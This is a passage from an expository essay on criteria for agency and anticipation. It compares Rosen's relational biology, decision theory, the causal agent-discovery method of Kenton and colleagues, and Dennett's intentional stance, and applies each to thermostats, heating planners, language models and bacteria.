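Here E is the state of the system, the p's are its parameters, and H is the rule that gives the later state. A language model fits this description, but so does their own equation for an organism, which gives the organism's next signal as a function of its present signal and surroundings. If E stands for the signal and surroundings together, the two equations have the same form.

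Updating parameters doesn't separate the two cases either, because Soto-Astorga and Letelier's description of a cell also includes it. They describe the cell's behaviour as a table of probabilities that link signals to actions. An entry goes up whenever the cell responds to that signal with that action and keeps its organisation.

They answer part of this objection by saying that an organism, unlike a falling rock, has a regulatory network that has already predicted changes in its surroundings when it selects what to do. This is a reasonable answer, but it abandons the premise, because it means that a fully deterministic system can anticipate events if something inside it predicts them.

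The premise could still be true if no list of states describes an organism completely. Rosen believed that none does, and he tried to prove it with his theorem.

### Statistics and models that run ahead

The planner is a computer program with a fixed equation, and it predicts what the room will do before it happens. If it forecasts three hours in a millisecond, its model runs about ten million times faster than the room. So the claim that computer programs in general lack fast internal models is false.

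The premise is more plausible for language models, because nobody wrote an equation for the room into one. Soto-Astorga and Letelier say that a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) only summarises past correlations and has no dynamics of its own. But that distribution is only the output of a network with many layers. They make the same distinction themselves when they discuss cells, where they treat the table of probabilities as an observer's description of what a physical network does. Whether anything in a language model's layers tracks the temperature of a room depends on the network, and can't be determined from the form of its output.

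They also cite Louie's view that Rosen's theory of anticipation has nothing to do with probability. That view doesn't exclude models that use probabilities. If the planner's heater started only seven times in ten, the planner would need that figure to forecast well, and it would still be acting on a forecast.

An experiment would be more useful here than a definition. Suppose the language model writes a line of reasoning before each command, such as a note that the room will be at 17 degrees in three hours without heating. An investigator changes the 17 to 25 and lets the model continue. If the command changes from "on" to "off", the written forecast controls the heater, as the stored number does in the forecast trigger. If the command stays the same, the note probably had no effect on it. The result may well vary between models, and for a model that writes no forecast, investigators would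 have to examine its internal computations. Soto-Astorga and Letelier report no such experiment.

The best defense of this argument is that such a forecast would still be about text, since a language model's computations concern sequences of tokens and not a natural system. This fairly describes a model that only continues documents. But once a program adds real thermometer readings to the log, those tokens depend on the room's temperature, and a prediction of the next reading can be wrong about that temperature.

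### The same program on different hardware

The premise about substrate neutrality excludes every computer, including the planner, regardless of how it is wired. A locksmith can make the same key from brass or steel, and the brass key still opens the lock. Similarly, the planner's program could run on a laptop or, slowly, with pencil and paper, but the planner in the room is still a physical object. The planner's thermometer produces a voltage, which produces a number, so its calculation is related to the real room in the way Rosen required of a model.

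The best support for the premise comes from Bishop and Nasuto's work on consciousness. They argue that a physical object doesn't compute anything in itself, because somebody has to decide which physical states count as which symbols. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" means "true", but "or" if "high" means "false". Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, reply that computation is a real property of certain physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical facts still don't determine where the mechanism's boundaries are or how to interpret its states.

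Even if this is right, the planner's heater comes on at 18 degrees under either labelling, because the labels aren't part of the circuit. Bishop and Nasuto also repeat the philosopher John Searle's point that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. That comparison may work for consciousness, but it is a poor fit for anticipation, because a computer's forecast is a real forecast and the planner's heater warms real air.

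The premise also conflicts with relational biology, since Rosen defined (M,R)-systems by how their processes are connected, whatever they are made of. According to *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023), Rosen's argument about computation assumes that living systems can be modelled independently of their material. Disqualifying a program for this kind of independence would also disqualify Rosen's model of an organism.

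Soto-Astorga and Letelier could reply that the important difference is historical. A cell's regulatory network is part of its metabolism, and the cell's own interactions with its surroundings have shaped it, whereas an engineer matched the planner to the room. This is a real difference in how the match came about, but the planner is still matched to the room.

### Mistakes and self-made environments

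Soto-Astorga and Letelier write that "simple systems do not make mistakes". By their standard, an organism makes a mistake when its action endangers its own organisation, and a language model has no comparable stake in keeping the room warm.

This is the strongest of the four premises. It seems true of present language models, and it doesn't depend on any theory of computation, since a machine that made and maintained its own parts could have such a norm. But it doesn't show that language models are reactive. A reactive system responds only to present conditions, not to predictions, and a system with no stake in the outcome can still respond to a prediction, as the planner does every hour.

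Soto-Astorga and Letelier also conclude that a reactive system can't help to create its own environment. In the ordinary sense this is false, because even a thermostat changes the temperature that it will measure next. They have something more demanding in mind, which they explain using three levels of description:

- Level 0: the organism sorts signals from objects that already exist.
- Level 1: it also adjusts its responses with experience, but the objects are still given.
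- Level 2: its objects are stable patterns that arise from its own perceiving and acting.

They expect artificial evolution to run out of novelty unless it reaches Level 2, because a fixed environment offers only so much to adapt to. In their view, a language model takes its world from other beings rather than constructing one. This description is reasonable for a model trained only on human text. It is less clear for an agent that writes files and programs and then has to work with them, since the agent has made part of its own environment. The three levels don't specify how large that part has to be.

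### Rosen's theorem

Rosen's broader argument, from 1991, applies to all programs. It relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. *Topology and Life Redux* (Louie and Kercel, 2007) defines a model as simulable if an algorithm can define it, so that a Turing machine could run it. A system is a mechanism if all its models are simulable, and complex if at least one is not.

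The theorem is that no mechanism contains a closed path of efficient causation. In Rosen's view organisms do contain one, because they make all their own machinery, so every organism has at least one model that no Turing machine can simulate. Under the theorem, an organism can still have any number of other models that run on a computer.

In a 2006 paper, Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct the proof, which assumes that a closed system is a mechanism and derives a contradiction:

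1. If the system is a mechanism, a finite list of states describes it completely, and it is the sum of its parts.
2. In a mechanism, each function belongs to a separate part.
3. In the (M,R)-system that Rosen used for the proof, the catalyst f has two functions, since it turns food into products and also turns products into the repairer Φ. It must therefore consist of two parts.
4. The system has to make both parts of f, so Φ now has two functions and must also consist of two parts.
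5. The system then has to make both parts of Φ, which requires further parts, and so on without end. A finite system can't do this, so the closed system isn't a mechanism.

### One part with two functions

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each function belongs to a separate part, which Chu and Ho call the localization hypothesis. This assumption seems false for ordinary machines, since a single chip can run both a display and a heater.

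Chu and Ho test the assumption on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by simple rules. The grid can imitate any computer. Suppose we treat two identical grids, one running a machine and the other blank, as a single system. If functions belong to particular parts, then some cell in the first grid performs a function of the machine. If the machine runs on the second grid instead and the first is blank, the same cell is still there, described by the same variable, but it no longer performs any function.

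What a part does therefore depends on the rest of the system. Chu and Ho conclude that the proof fails whether or not machines must satisfy the localization hypothesis. If they need not, then failing to satisfy it doesn't distinguish closed systems from machines. If they must, Rosen's own diagram of a Turing machine doesn't represent a machine. This is a strong objection to the proof, but it doesn't establish that organisms are machines, and Chu and Ho claim only that they might be.

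Louie called their argument "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, list Louie's three reasons and reply to each:

| Louie's objection | Chu and Ho's reply |
|---|---|
| Rosen proved the theorem, so an example that contradicts it must be wrong | A correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and in any case they only examined Rosen's own example of a machine |
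| They define "mechanism" incorrectly, by treating a one-way implication as an equivalence | Their argument uses only the direction that Louie accepts |
| They draw the closed system incorrectly | Their diagram is formally identical to Rosen's, and the argument doesn't use its details |

These replies seem right. None of the three objections, at least as Chu and Ho report them, defends the localization hypothesis.

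Louie and Kercel also argue from ambiguity. In an (M,R)-system, the same thing can have more than one role. For example, B is a product when f makes it and a process when it makes Φ. They hold that the loop is inherently ambiguous and that computation, by definition, excludes ambiguity.

### A program that satisfies the equations

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, wrote Rosen's equations in the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. Any expression in it can act on any other, and the one on the left acts on the one on the right. An expression's position therefore determines its role, which removes the ambiguity. The equations are

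fA = B,  ΦB = f,  Bf = Φ

Replacing B with fA, and Φ with (fA)f, leaves one equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The problem is to find an f that G leaves unchanged, called a fixed point of G. The λ-calculus has a standard expression, Y, that produces a fixed point for any operation, so f = YG is a solution. It is a finite program, so a computer can run it.

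However, the program never reaches a result. To evaluate f, the computer replaces it with ((fA)f)(fA), which also begins with f, so the computer has to replace that f too, and so on forever. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that the computation never halts. They also accept that Rosen's proof might be correct under his narrow definition of simulation, which is in terms of machines that halt, but they reply that the theory of computation has to include programs that run forever. This is reasonable, since a heating controller should keep running, but a heating controller gives an output every hour, unlike this program.

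Mossio and colleagues offer their solution only as proof that solutions exist, and say there are unlimited others. The small (M,R)-system with two foods and two catalysts is a better example. Its tables fit into a few lines of code. Given food a₁, the program makes b₁, then Φ, then f, and repeats the cycle with a definite result at every step.

Defenders of Rosen also call closed loops impredicative, meaning roughly that they define something in terms of a collection that already includes it. They argue that no algorithm can handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations define three things in terms of one another, which is ordinary recursion. They add that impredicative definitions can be computable, as in System F, a logical system that helped in the design of programming languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey had used the argument from impredicativity,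 but by 2008 they had accepted that being impredicative does not necessarily make a system uncomputable.

### Simulating closure and being closed

Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that no computer can be an authentic model of closure in his sense, and claim only that a computer can simulate it. Their reason is that when the two-food program runs, f, Φ and b₁ are only data in the computer's memory. The processor carries out all the computation, and nothing in the loop produces the processor.

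The dispute therefore involves two questions. The first is whether a program can reproduce the pattern of closure, and the two-food example suggests that it can. The second is whether running this program makes the computer itself closed. It doesn't, and neither side claims it does.

Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, also separate closure from computability. They consider it uncontroversial that organisms must make their own catalysts, though they think there has been confusion about how Rosen reached closure. They say the further claim, that an organism "cannot have simulable models", has led to much argument. This wording is stronger than Louie and Kercel's, which requires only one model that isn't simulable.

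Siekmann regards Rosen's relational models as mechanistic models with particular assumptions, not as an alternative to them. Applied mathematicians usually treat a model as a hypothesis about a possible mechanism, whereas Rosen wanted a model to represent the system's actual causal relations. Siekmann thinks an ordinary mathematical model could include closure.

Later work has concentrated on adding time to Rosen's (M,R)-systems. Korbak argues that Rosen's proof treats living systems as unchanging in time, and that it fails once a simple reformulation includes time. In the two-food example, today's catalyst makes a product, the product makes a repairer, and the repairer makes tomorrow's catalyst. Nothing has to exist before it is made, so a computer can follow the process one step at a time. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) also add time to an extension of (M,R)-systems, which they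 use as a framework for simple forms of anticipation and adaptation.

Some researchers still defend Rosen's conclusion. Soto-Astorga and Letelier acknowledge that it is contested, but they cite Soto-Astorga's 2025 master's thesis as suggesting that no machine can realise the organisation that anticipation requires. The thesis applies a generalised form of Turing's analysis. Mossio and colleagues think that a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic processes in the cell that a step-by-step simulation can't approximate. Rosen's proof from closure probably fails, but whether life is computable is still an open question.

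### Whether agency depends on the answer

If Rosen was right, every organism has a model that no computer can run. The planner would still compare eight schedules and act on its forecasts, so the theorem wouldn't show that it only reacts. The theorem would matter for agency only if the uncomputable aspect of an organism affected what the organism did. Chu and Ho end their 2007 reply with a list of open questions, including what a computer simulation of such systems would fail to capture. Without an answer, an investigator can't tell from the theorem what to look for in a particular machine.

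If Rosen was wrong, a computer might be able to simulate a whole cell, but it still wouldn't make its own chips. Farnsworth (2023), in *How biological codes break causal chains to enable autonomy for organisms*, argues that autonomy, meaning freedom from outside control, requires closure to efficient causation and a boundary where outside events become signals the organism responds to, rather than simply causing its behaviour. Whether or not Rosen's theorem is true, people who require closure for agency would therefore deny that present programs are agents, while people who require only action on forecasts would count the planner as one.

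A machine that made all its own chips, sensors and heaters would be a harder case. It would be closed to efficient causation, so by Rosen's theorem it would have a model that no computer could simulate, even though engineers had designed the first one from ordinary parts. Louie seems to allow for such a machine. In a passage that Chu and Ho quote, he insists that Rosen called life noncomputable but never said that artificial life was impossible. On that reading, the theorem implies that this machine would not be a mechanism in Rosen's sense, but it doesn't limit what engineers can build.

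## Decision theory and causality: choosing an action for its consequences

In decision theory, an agent has beliefs about what each possible action would lead to, has preferences among the results, and takes the action with the best expected result. The definition does not depend on whether the agent makes its own parts or whether a computer could simulate it. As usually stated, it covers the planner, the thermostat and stones, although it seems to leave out the thermostat.

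### The planner as a maximiser of expected utility

The beliefs are probabilities, and a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

To apply this to the planner, suppose it loses 1 point for each hour of heating and 10 points for each degree the room is below 18 at the end of an hour. It gives a probability of 0.2 to the sun coming out, in which case an unheated room keeps its temperature for the hour. The room is at 18 degrees, and the planner needs to look only one hour ahead.

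- Off: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8
- On: −1, since the room ends at 19 or 20

The planner turns the heater on. It would leave it off only if it put the chance of the room falling to 17 degrees below one in ten. At 19 degrees the room can't fall below 18 within the hour, so "off" scores 0, "on" scores −1, and the planner leaves the heater off. These are the same choices as before, but the planner can now handle uncertain forecasts and choose the least bad option when every schedule lets the room get cold.

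In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained how such numbers could be derived from preferences among gambles. Suppose the people in the room are indifferent between paying for an hour of heating and running a one-in-ten risk of 17 degrees. If 17 degrees counts as a loss of 10 points, the hour of heating must count as a loss of 1. They proved that numbers like these exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't reverse the preference between them. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived the probabilities as well, from preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown facts, such as the weather.

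These theorems derive numbers from preferences. They show that a consistent chooser can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that it calculates anything or that the numbers explain its choices. They also don't limit what can count as an outcome, which causes most of the problems.

### A utility function for a stone

An outcome can be a whole history, meaning the full record of what a system observed and did. Any system perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it acts as it actually does and 0 to all others.

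Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with discussing this point, which others had made before. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, extends the argument to every object in the universe, such as a stone rolling down a hill, which maximises the function that assigns 1 to rolling down that hill.

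An even simpler trick is to use a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, which makes any action optimal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) remark in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that such a description yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

All seven test systems therefore satisfy the bare definition, which can separate them only if we restrict the allowed utilities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this, either by letting utility depend only on things other than the system's own actions or by penalising complicated utility functions.

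The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* uses a restriction of the first kind, in which only the state of the world at a final time has value. This restriction rules out some behaviour in the room example. Suppose only the temperature at hour three matters. A system that reads 21 at hour one could let the room cool to 19, but it heats for an hour, then stops, and the room ends at 21. When the same system reads 20 at hour two, it could heat the room to 21, but it lets the room cool to 19. No utility function that ranks 19 and 21 differently is consistent with both choices.

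But the stone still qualifies, because it has no alternatives and so does the best it can by any standard. The heating controllers also qualify, even with sensible utilities. The thermostat set to 18 makes the right choices for someone who minds only temperatures below 17, and the forecast trigger makes the right ones for someone who minds anything below 20. An observer can exclude both by insisting on a limit of 18, but that assumes the goal that the definition was meant to help identify. The copied controller would still qualify, because it makes the same choices as the planner.

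### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it doesn't qualify because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

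Structural causal models make this precise. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of its causes and random noise. For one hour in the room, the variables could be the present temperature T, the heater setting u and the next temperature. The copied controller sets u to 1 if T is below 19, and the next temperature is T − 1 + 2u. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. For example, someone who holds the heater's switch down replaces the controller's rule with u = 1, and the model still gives the correct next temperature.

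Kenton and colleagues then add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable to specify how that variable depends on its causes. The heater's mechanism is the rule "on below 19", and the next temperature's mechanism is the room's equation. Holding the switch down for an hour changes an ordinary variable, while rewiring the heater changes a mechanism. If the same situation occurs many times, a changed mechanism lasts long enough for a system to learn about it.

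Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

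| Mouse lands where it meant to (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that learns from repeated trials will change its rule to match. The experimenter can use this to find out which variable is the decision and which is the goal:

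1. Change one variable, hold all the others fixed except one, and see whether that one responds. Draw an arrow if it does, and repeat this for every pair. For the mouse, this gives arrows from the ice and from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the downstream effects of the variable at its start. If the mouse's position no longer has anything to do with getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position therefore matters only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and that response remains.
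3. Cut the effects of the responding variable. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, its rule stops responding to the cheese. The rule was therefore responding because of what the choice could achieve.
4. Where an arrow passes both tests, label the responding variable a decision and the variable at the arrow's start a utility.

Going left or right turns out to be the decision, and getting the cheese turns out to be the goal. Reaching this result requires a list of the variables, but no initial assumption about which is the decision or the goal.

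Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under certain assumptions. Each agent must always choose what is best for it and break ties the same way every time, as the planner does by heating as late as possible. The experimenter must also be able to change every mechanism to any form, in a way the agent can learn about. These requirements are strong, and the last is the hardest to meet outside a simulation.

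### The rewired heater

One of the borderline cases in *Discovering Agents* is a heater that someone has altered so that it cools. In the test room, an hour with the heater on now costs 3 degrees, and an hour with it off still costs 1:

T(next) = T − 1 − 2u

| Temperature at hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater never on | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
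| Thermostat | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Forecast trigger | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Planner with the old equation, and its copy | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Planner that relearns its equation | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

The forecast trigger does worst. It forecasts that the temperature will reach 17 degrees in three hours and switches the heater on to prevent this, but the temperature reaches 17 degrees in one hour. From then on, each colder reading produces a colder forecast, which keeps the heater on.

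The planner with the old equation makes the same mistake a little later. At 18 degrees it turns on the heater, expecting 19, but then reads 15. At 15 it still calculates that heating will help. If a program refits the equation after that reading, the planner calculates that it will lose 40 points in the next hour with the heater off and 61 with it on. It still can't warm the room, but it stops using the heater because running it now makes the room colder.

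The copy keeps following the rule "on below 19". Retraining would change this only if the training data included new choices from a planner that had already relearned its equation.

### Whether the training counts as part of the system

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt to the altered heater. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and reward, the same way. The trained policy usually stays fixed after training, so it isn't an agent by itself, but the whole training process is. They accept that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get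 much of their goal-directedness from that process.

This makes the choice of boundary decisive for most of the test systems:

| System | Adapts as it stands | Adapts together with what created it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, if its designers learn of the change |
| Forecast trigger | No | Yes, if its designers learn of the change |
| Planner with a fixed equation | No | Yes, if someone corrects the equation |
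| Planner that relearns | Yes | Yes |
| Copied controller | No | Yes, by retraining on a corrected planner |
| Language model with commands | Depends on what counts as its policy | Probably, if its makers train on the new logs |
| Bacterium | No evidence that a single cell does | Yes, over generations |

The bacterium's entry is based on the breeding experiment with *E. coli*, which was the right kind of intervention because it changed the effect of preparing early.

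The language model is harder to classify. After the rewiring, its log shows a drop of 3 degrees after every "on" command. A caretaker would notice this, so a good enough predictor of caretakers would soon predict that this one leaves the heater off, without any change to the network. The model has adapted if its policy is the rule that leads from the latest reading to a command, but not if its policy is the rule that leads from the whole log to a command, because the same log would have produced the same command before the rewiring. Ryan Carey raised the general problem in a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*. To apply the definition to a physical system, one first has to know what counts as a policy, and a physical description of the system doesn't specify that.

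Including the creation process also lets many ordinary objects qualify as agents. Somebody made a key or a bridge for a reason, and would have made it differently if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* gives an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the reading instead makes the thermometer the goal. Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable, since someone did decide to produce a particular thermometer. That seems right, but the agent here is the designer, and few people would say that the thermometer itself has a goal.

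In practice, the choice of boundary depends on what one wants to know. To predict how an installed controller will behave when the heater fails, one should test it as it runs, which will show that the copy makes the room colder. One has to look at how the copy got its rule to explain why the rule suits the ordinary room so well.

### How this differs from acting on a forecast

A system meets Rosen's definition if a forecast drives its effector, and it meets the causal definition if the effect of acting explains the action. The forecast trigger and a planner that never updates its equation both meet Rosen's definition but fail the causal one. The trigger fails because its forecast leaves out the heater. The planner's failure is harder to accept, since at every step the planner compares what its actions would lead to.

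A system can also pass the causal test with very little forecasting. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. A heating controller of this type would keep an average score for "on" and for "off" at each temperature and usually pick the option with the higher score. After the rewiring, the score for "on" would fall until the controller stopped using the heater. The controller has no equation for the room and never computes a future temperature, so it anticipates only in the loose sense that Rosen's enzymes do.

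*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) brings the two approaches closer together. It adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents*, but also requires an agent to have a model of how actions relate to outcomes. The trigger fails this condition too. Whether the bandit meets it depends on whether a list of average scores counts as such a model.

The causal definition also explains more clearly how the future seems to affect the present. Kenton and colleagues note that it fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. In the mouse's diagram, an arrow leads from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule, although the mouse moves before it finds any cheese. The arrow connects two lasting regularities, and the mouse has learned about one of them, where the cheese tends to be, from earlier trials. Nothing travels backwards in time, just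 as nothing does in Rosen's theory.

### A predictor and an actor that share a goal neither has alone

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, closely resemble a predictor connected to an effector. Training makes the critic more accurate at predicting how much reward each action will bring. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose the reward is the planner's point score. At 18 degrees, in the ordinary room without sun, the critic predicts −10 for "off" and −1 for "on", so the actor turns the heater on. Then someone rewires the heater. The actor responds only to the critic's predictions, so it keeps turning the heater on as long as they stay the same. Once the critic learns that "on" now brings −31, the actor leaves the heater off.

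The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds two agents in such a system. The actor's goal is a high predicted reward, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, but together they work towards it. Kenton and colleagues therefore offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and has a single agent maximising the reward, and they call it an equally accurate description.

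Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this came without an argument, and they supply one. They count a coarse model as valid if it gives the same results as the detailed model under every intervention that translates from one to the other. They prove that the single-agent model of the actor and critic is valid in this sense, and that its agent always chooses optimally with respect to the reward. In this precise sense, connecting a predictor to something that acts on its predictions can produce a goal that neither part has.

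It works only because the critic keeps learning. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour changes between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. They prove that grouping parts can't produce a non-trivial agent if none of the parts responds to a change in another mechanism. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the coarse description of a group keeps every distinction in what the group observes. The forecast trigger consists of a fixed thermometer, a fixed subtraction and a fixed switch, so no way of grouping them yields a non-trivial agent. The conclusion may not apply to the language model if the description keeps only the latest reading, because that discards the log from which the model detects the change.

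A critic under training has a goal even when nothing acts on its predictions. By the same reasoning, the screen forecast together with a program that trains it for accuracy counts as an agent whose goal is accuracy. This agent cannot influence the room as long as nobody acts on the display.

### The cost of the experiments and the choice of variables

A heater is easy to rewire, but testing whether a trained network, considered together with its training process, is an agent would require repeating the training in a world where the network's actions had different effects, and doing so for every effect of interest. This would be extremely expensive for a large language model, and impossible if the creation process is evolution or a company's past decisions.

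The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse's diagram has six variables, including the mechanisms. If each had only two settings, there would be 30 ordered pairs to test and 16 settings of the other variables for each pair, or 480 comparisons. With 20 variables there would be about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist. Kenton also suggested merging variables when there are too many, and expected this not to affect whether the procedure finds any agents, but had no results to support this.

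MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, call the earlier procedure theoretical rather than practical. They also object that it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their similar mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if the diagram includes mechanism variables but none if it leaves them out, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. They prefer a continuous measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour to a yes-or-no verdict. But they concede that their measure covers only the conditions under which the system has been observed, and that interventions may be needed to tell a true goal from one that happens to fit.

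The dependence on the choice of variables is harder to remove. Kenton et al. say in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that the procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". People who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and change each one, should still get the same answer, so the results aren't arbitrary.

The procedure assumes that decisions made for the same goal belong to a single agent, even when one is made by a person and another by a robot. It would therefore treat a resident who wants 18 degrees and a planner with the same target as one agent. Kenton and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

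Jørgensen and colleagues measured how far a group can be treated as a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the old levels, the single-agent model reduced the error by 89 per cent when the median vote decided, and by 95 per cent under the more elaborate Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 per cent. How far a group counts as one agent can therefore depend on how its members' choices are combined, even if the members stay the same. The experiment was feasible because the researchers could change any simulated citizen's preferences as often as they liked.

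## Behaviour: inferring goals from what a system does

The causal test in *Discovering Agents* requires an investigator to change how the world works and then wait for the system to adapt. People usually attribute goals just by watching. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this habit, arguing that a system has goals if ascribing them to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

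The intentional stance is Dennett's name for the strategy of treating something as a rational agent. The physical stance starts instead from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, and the design stance starts from what its designer meant it to do.

### When it pays to ascribe a goal

The intentional stance works well for a chess computer. Nobody could work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but a strong player can often guess it by asking which move would help most to win. The stance is a poor fit for a falling stone because, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes a parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly.

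The thermostat is a borderline case of a system with a goal. Dennett described it as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "heat when the room is below 18" and the goal "keep the room close to 18" are about equally short and predict its behaviour about equally well.

A system can have goals by Dennett's criterion without planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a policy network that plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The network resembles the copied controller, and the full program resembles the planner, at least roughly, so a copy can also have goals by this criterion.

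The criterion also seems to make agency depend on who is watching. Suppose an engineer has the chess computer's program and a faster machine to run it on. The engineer can predict every move exactly and gains nothing by mentioning goals, but the computer's opponent still benefits from doing so. It would be odd if the computer had a goal for one of them and not for the other. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject accounts that tie agency to an observer's frame of reference, because such accounts make agency a property of the perspective rather than the system. Richard Taylor raised a similar objection about purpose in 1950.

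Some researchers avoid comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and a certain goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a similar approach for systems that behave partly at random. This removes the engineer's advantage, but a consistent reading can still be empty, as when an observer credits a doorstop with a belief.

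### A contest between two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues keep the contest and turn it into a calculation. Their observer has two lists. One contains devices, which are rules for responding to inputs, and the other contains agents, each of which pursues a goal with some rate of mistakes. The observer works out how probable the system's actions are under each list, averaging over its entries. If the observer starts out thinking the two lists equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

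P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the actions under the list of agents, and M_d is their probability under the list of devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent's goal is one of the balloons, and it takes a shortest route there except when it makes a mistake. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

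| Behaviour | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

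The verdicts mostly agree with common sense. When an object takes the direct route to a balloon, the odds in favour of it being an agent are more than 900 to 1. Even the object that wasted 30 steps counts as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach by simple reactions alone.

In the random case, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than either list. The 92 per cent therefore means only that the devices were the better of two poor explanations.

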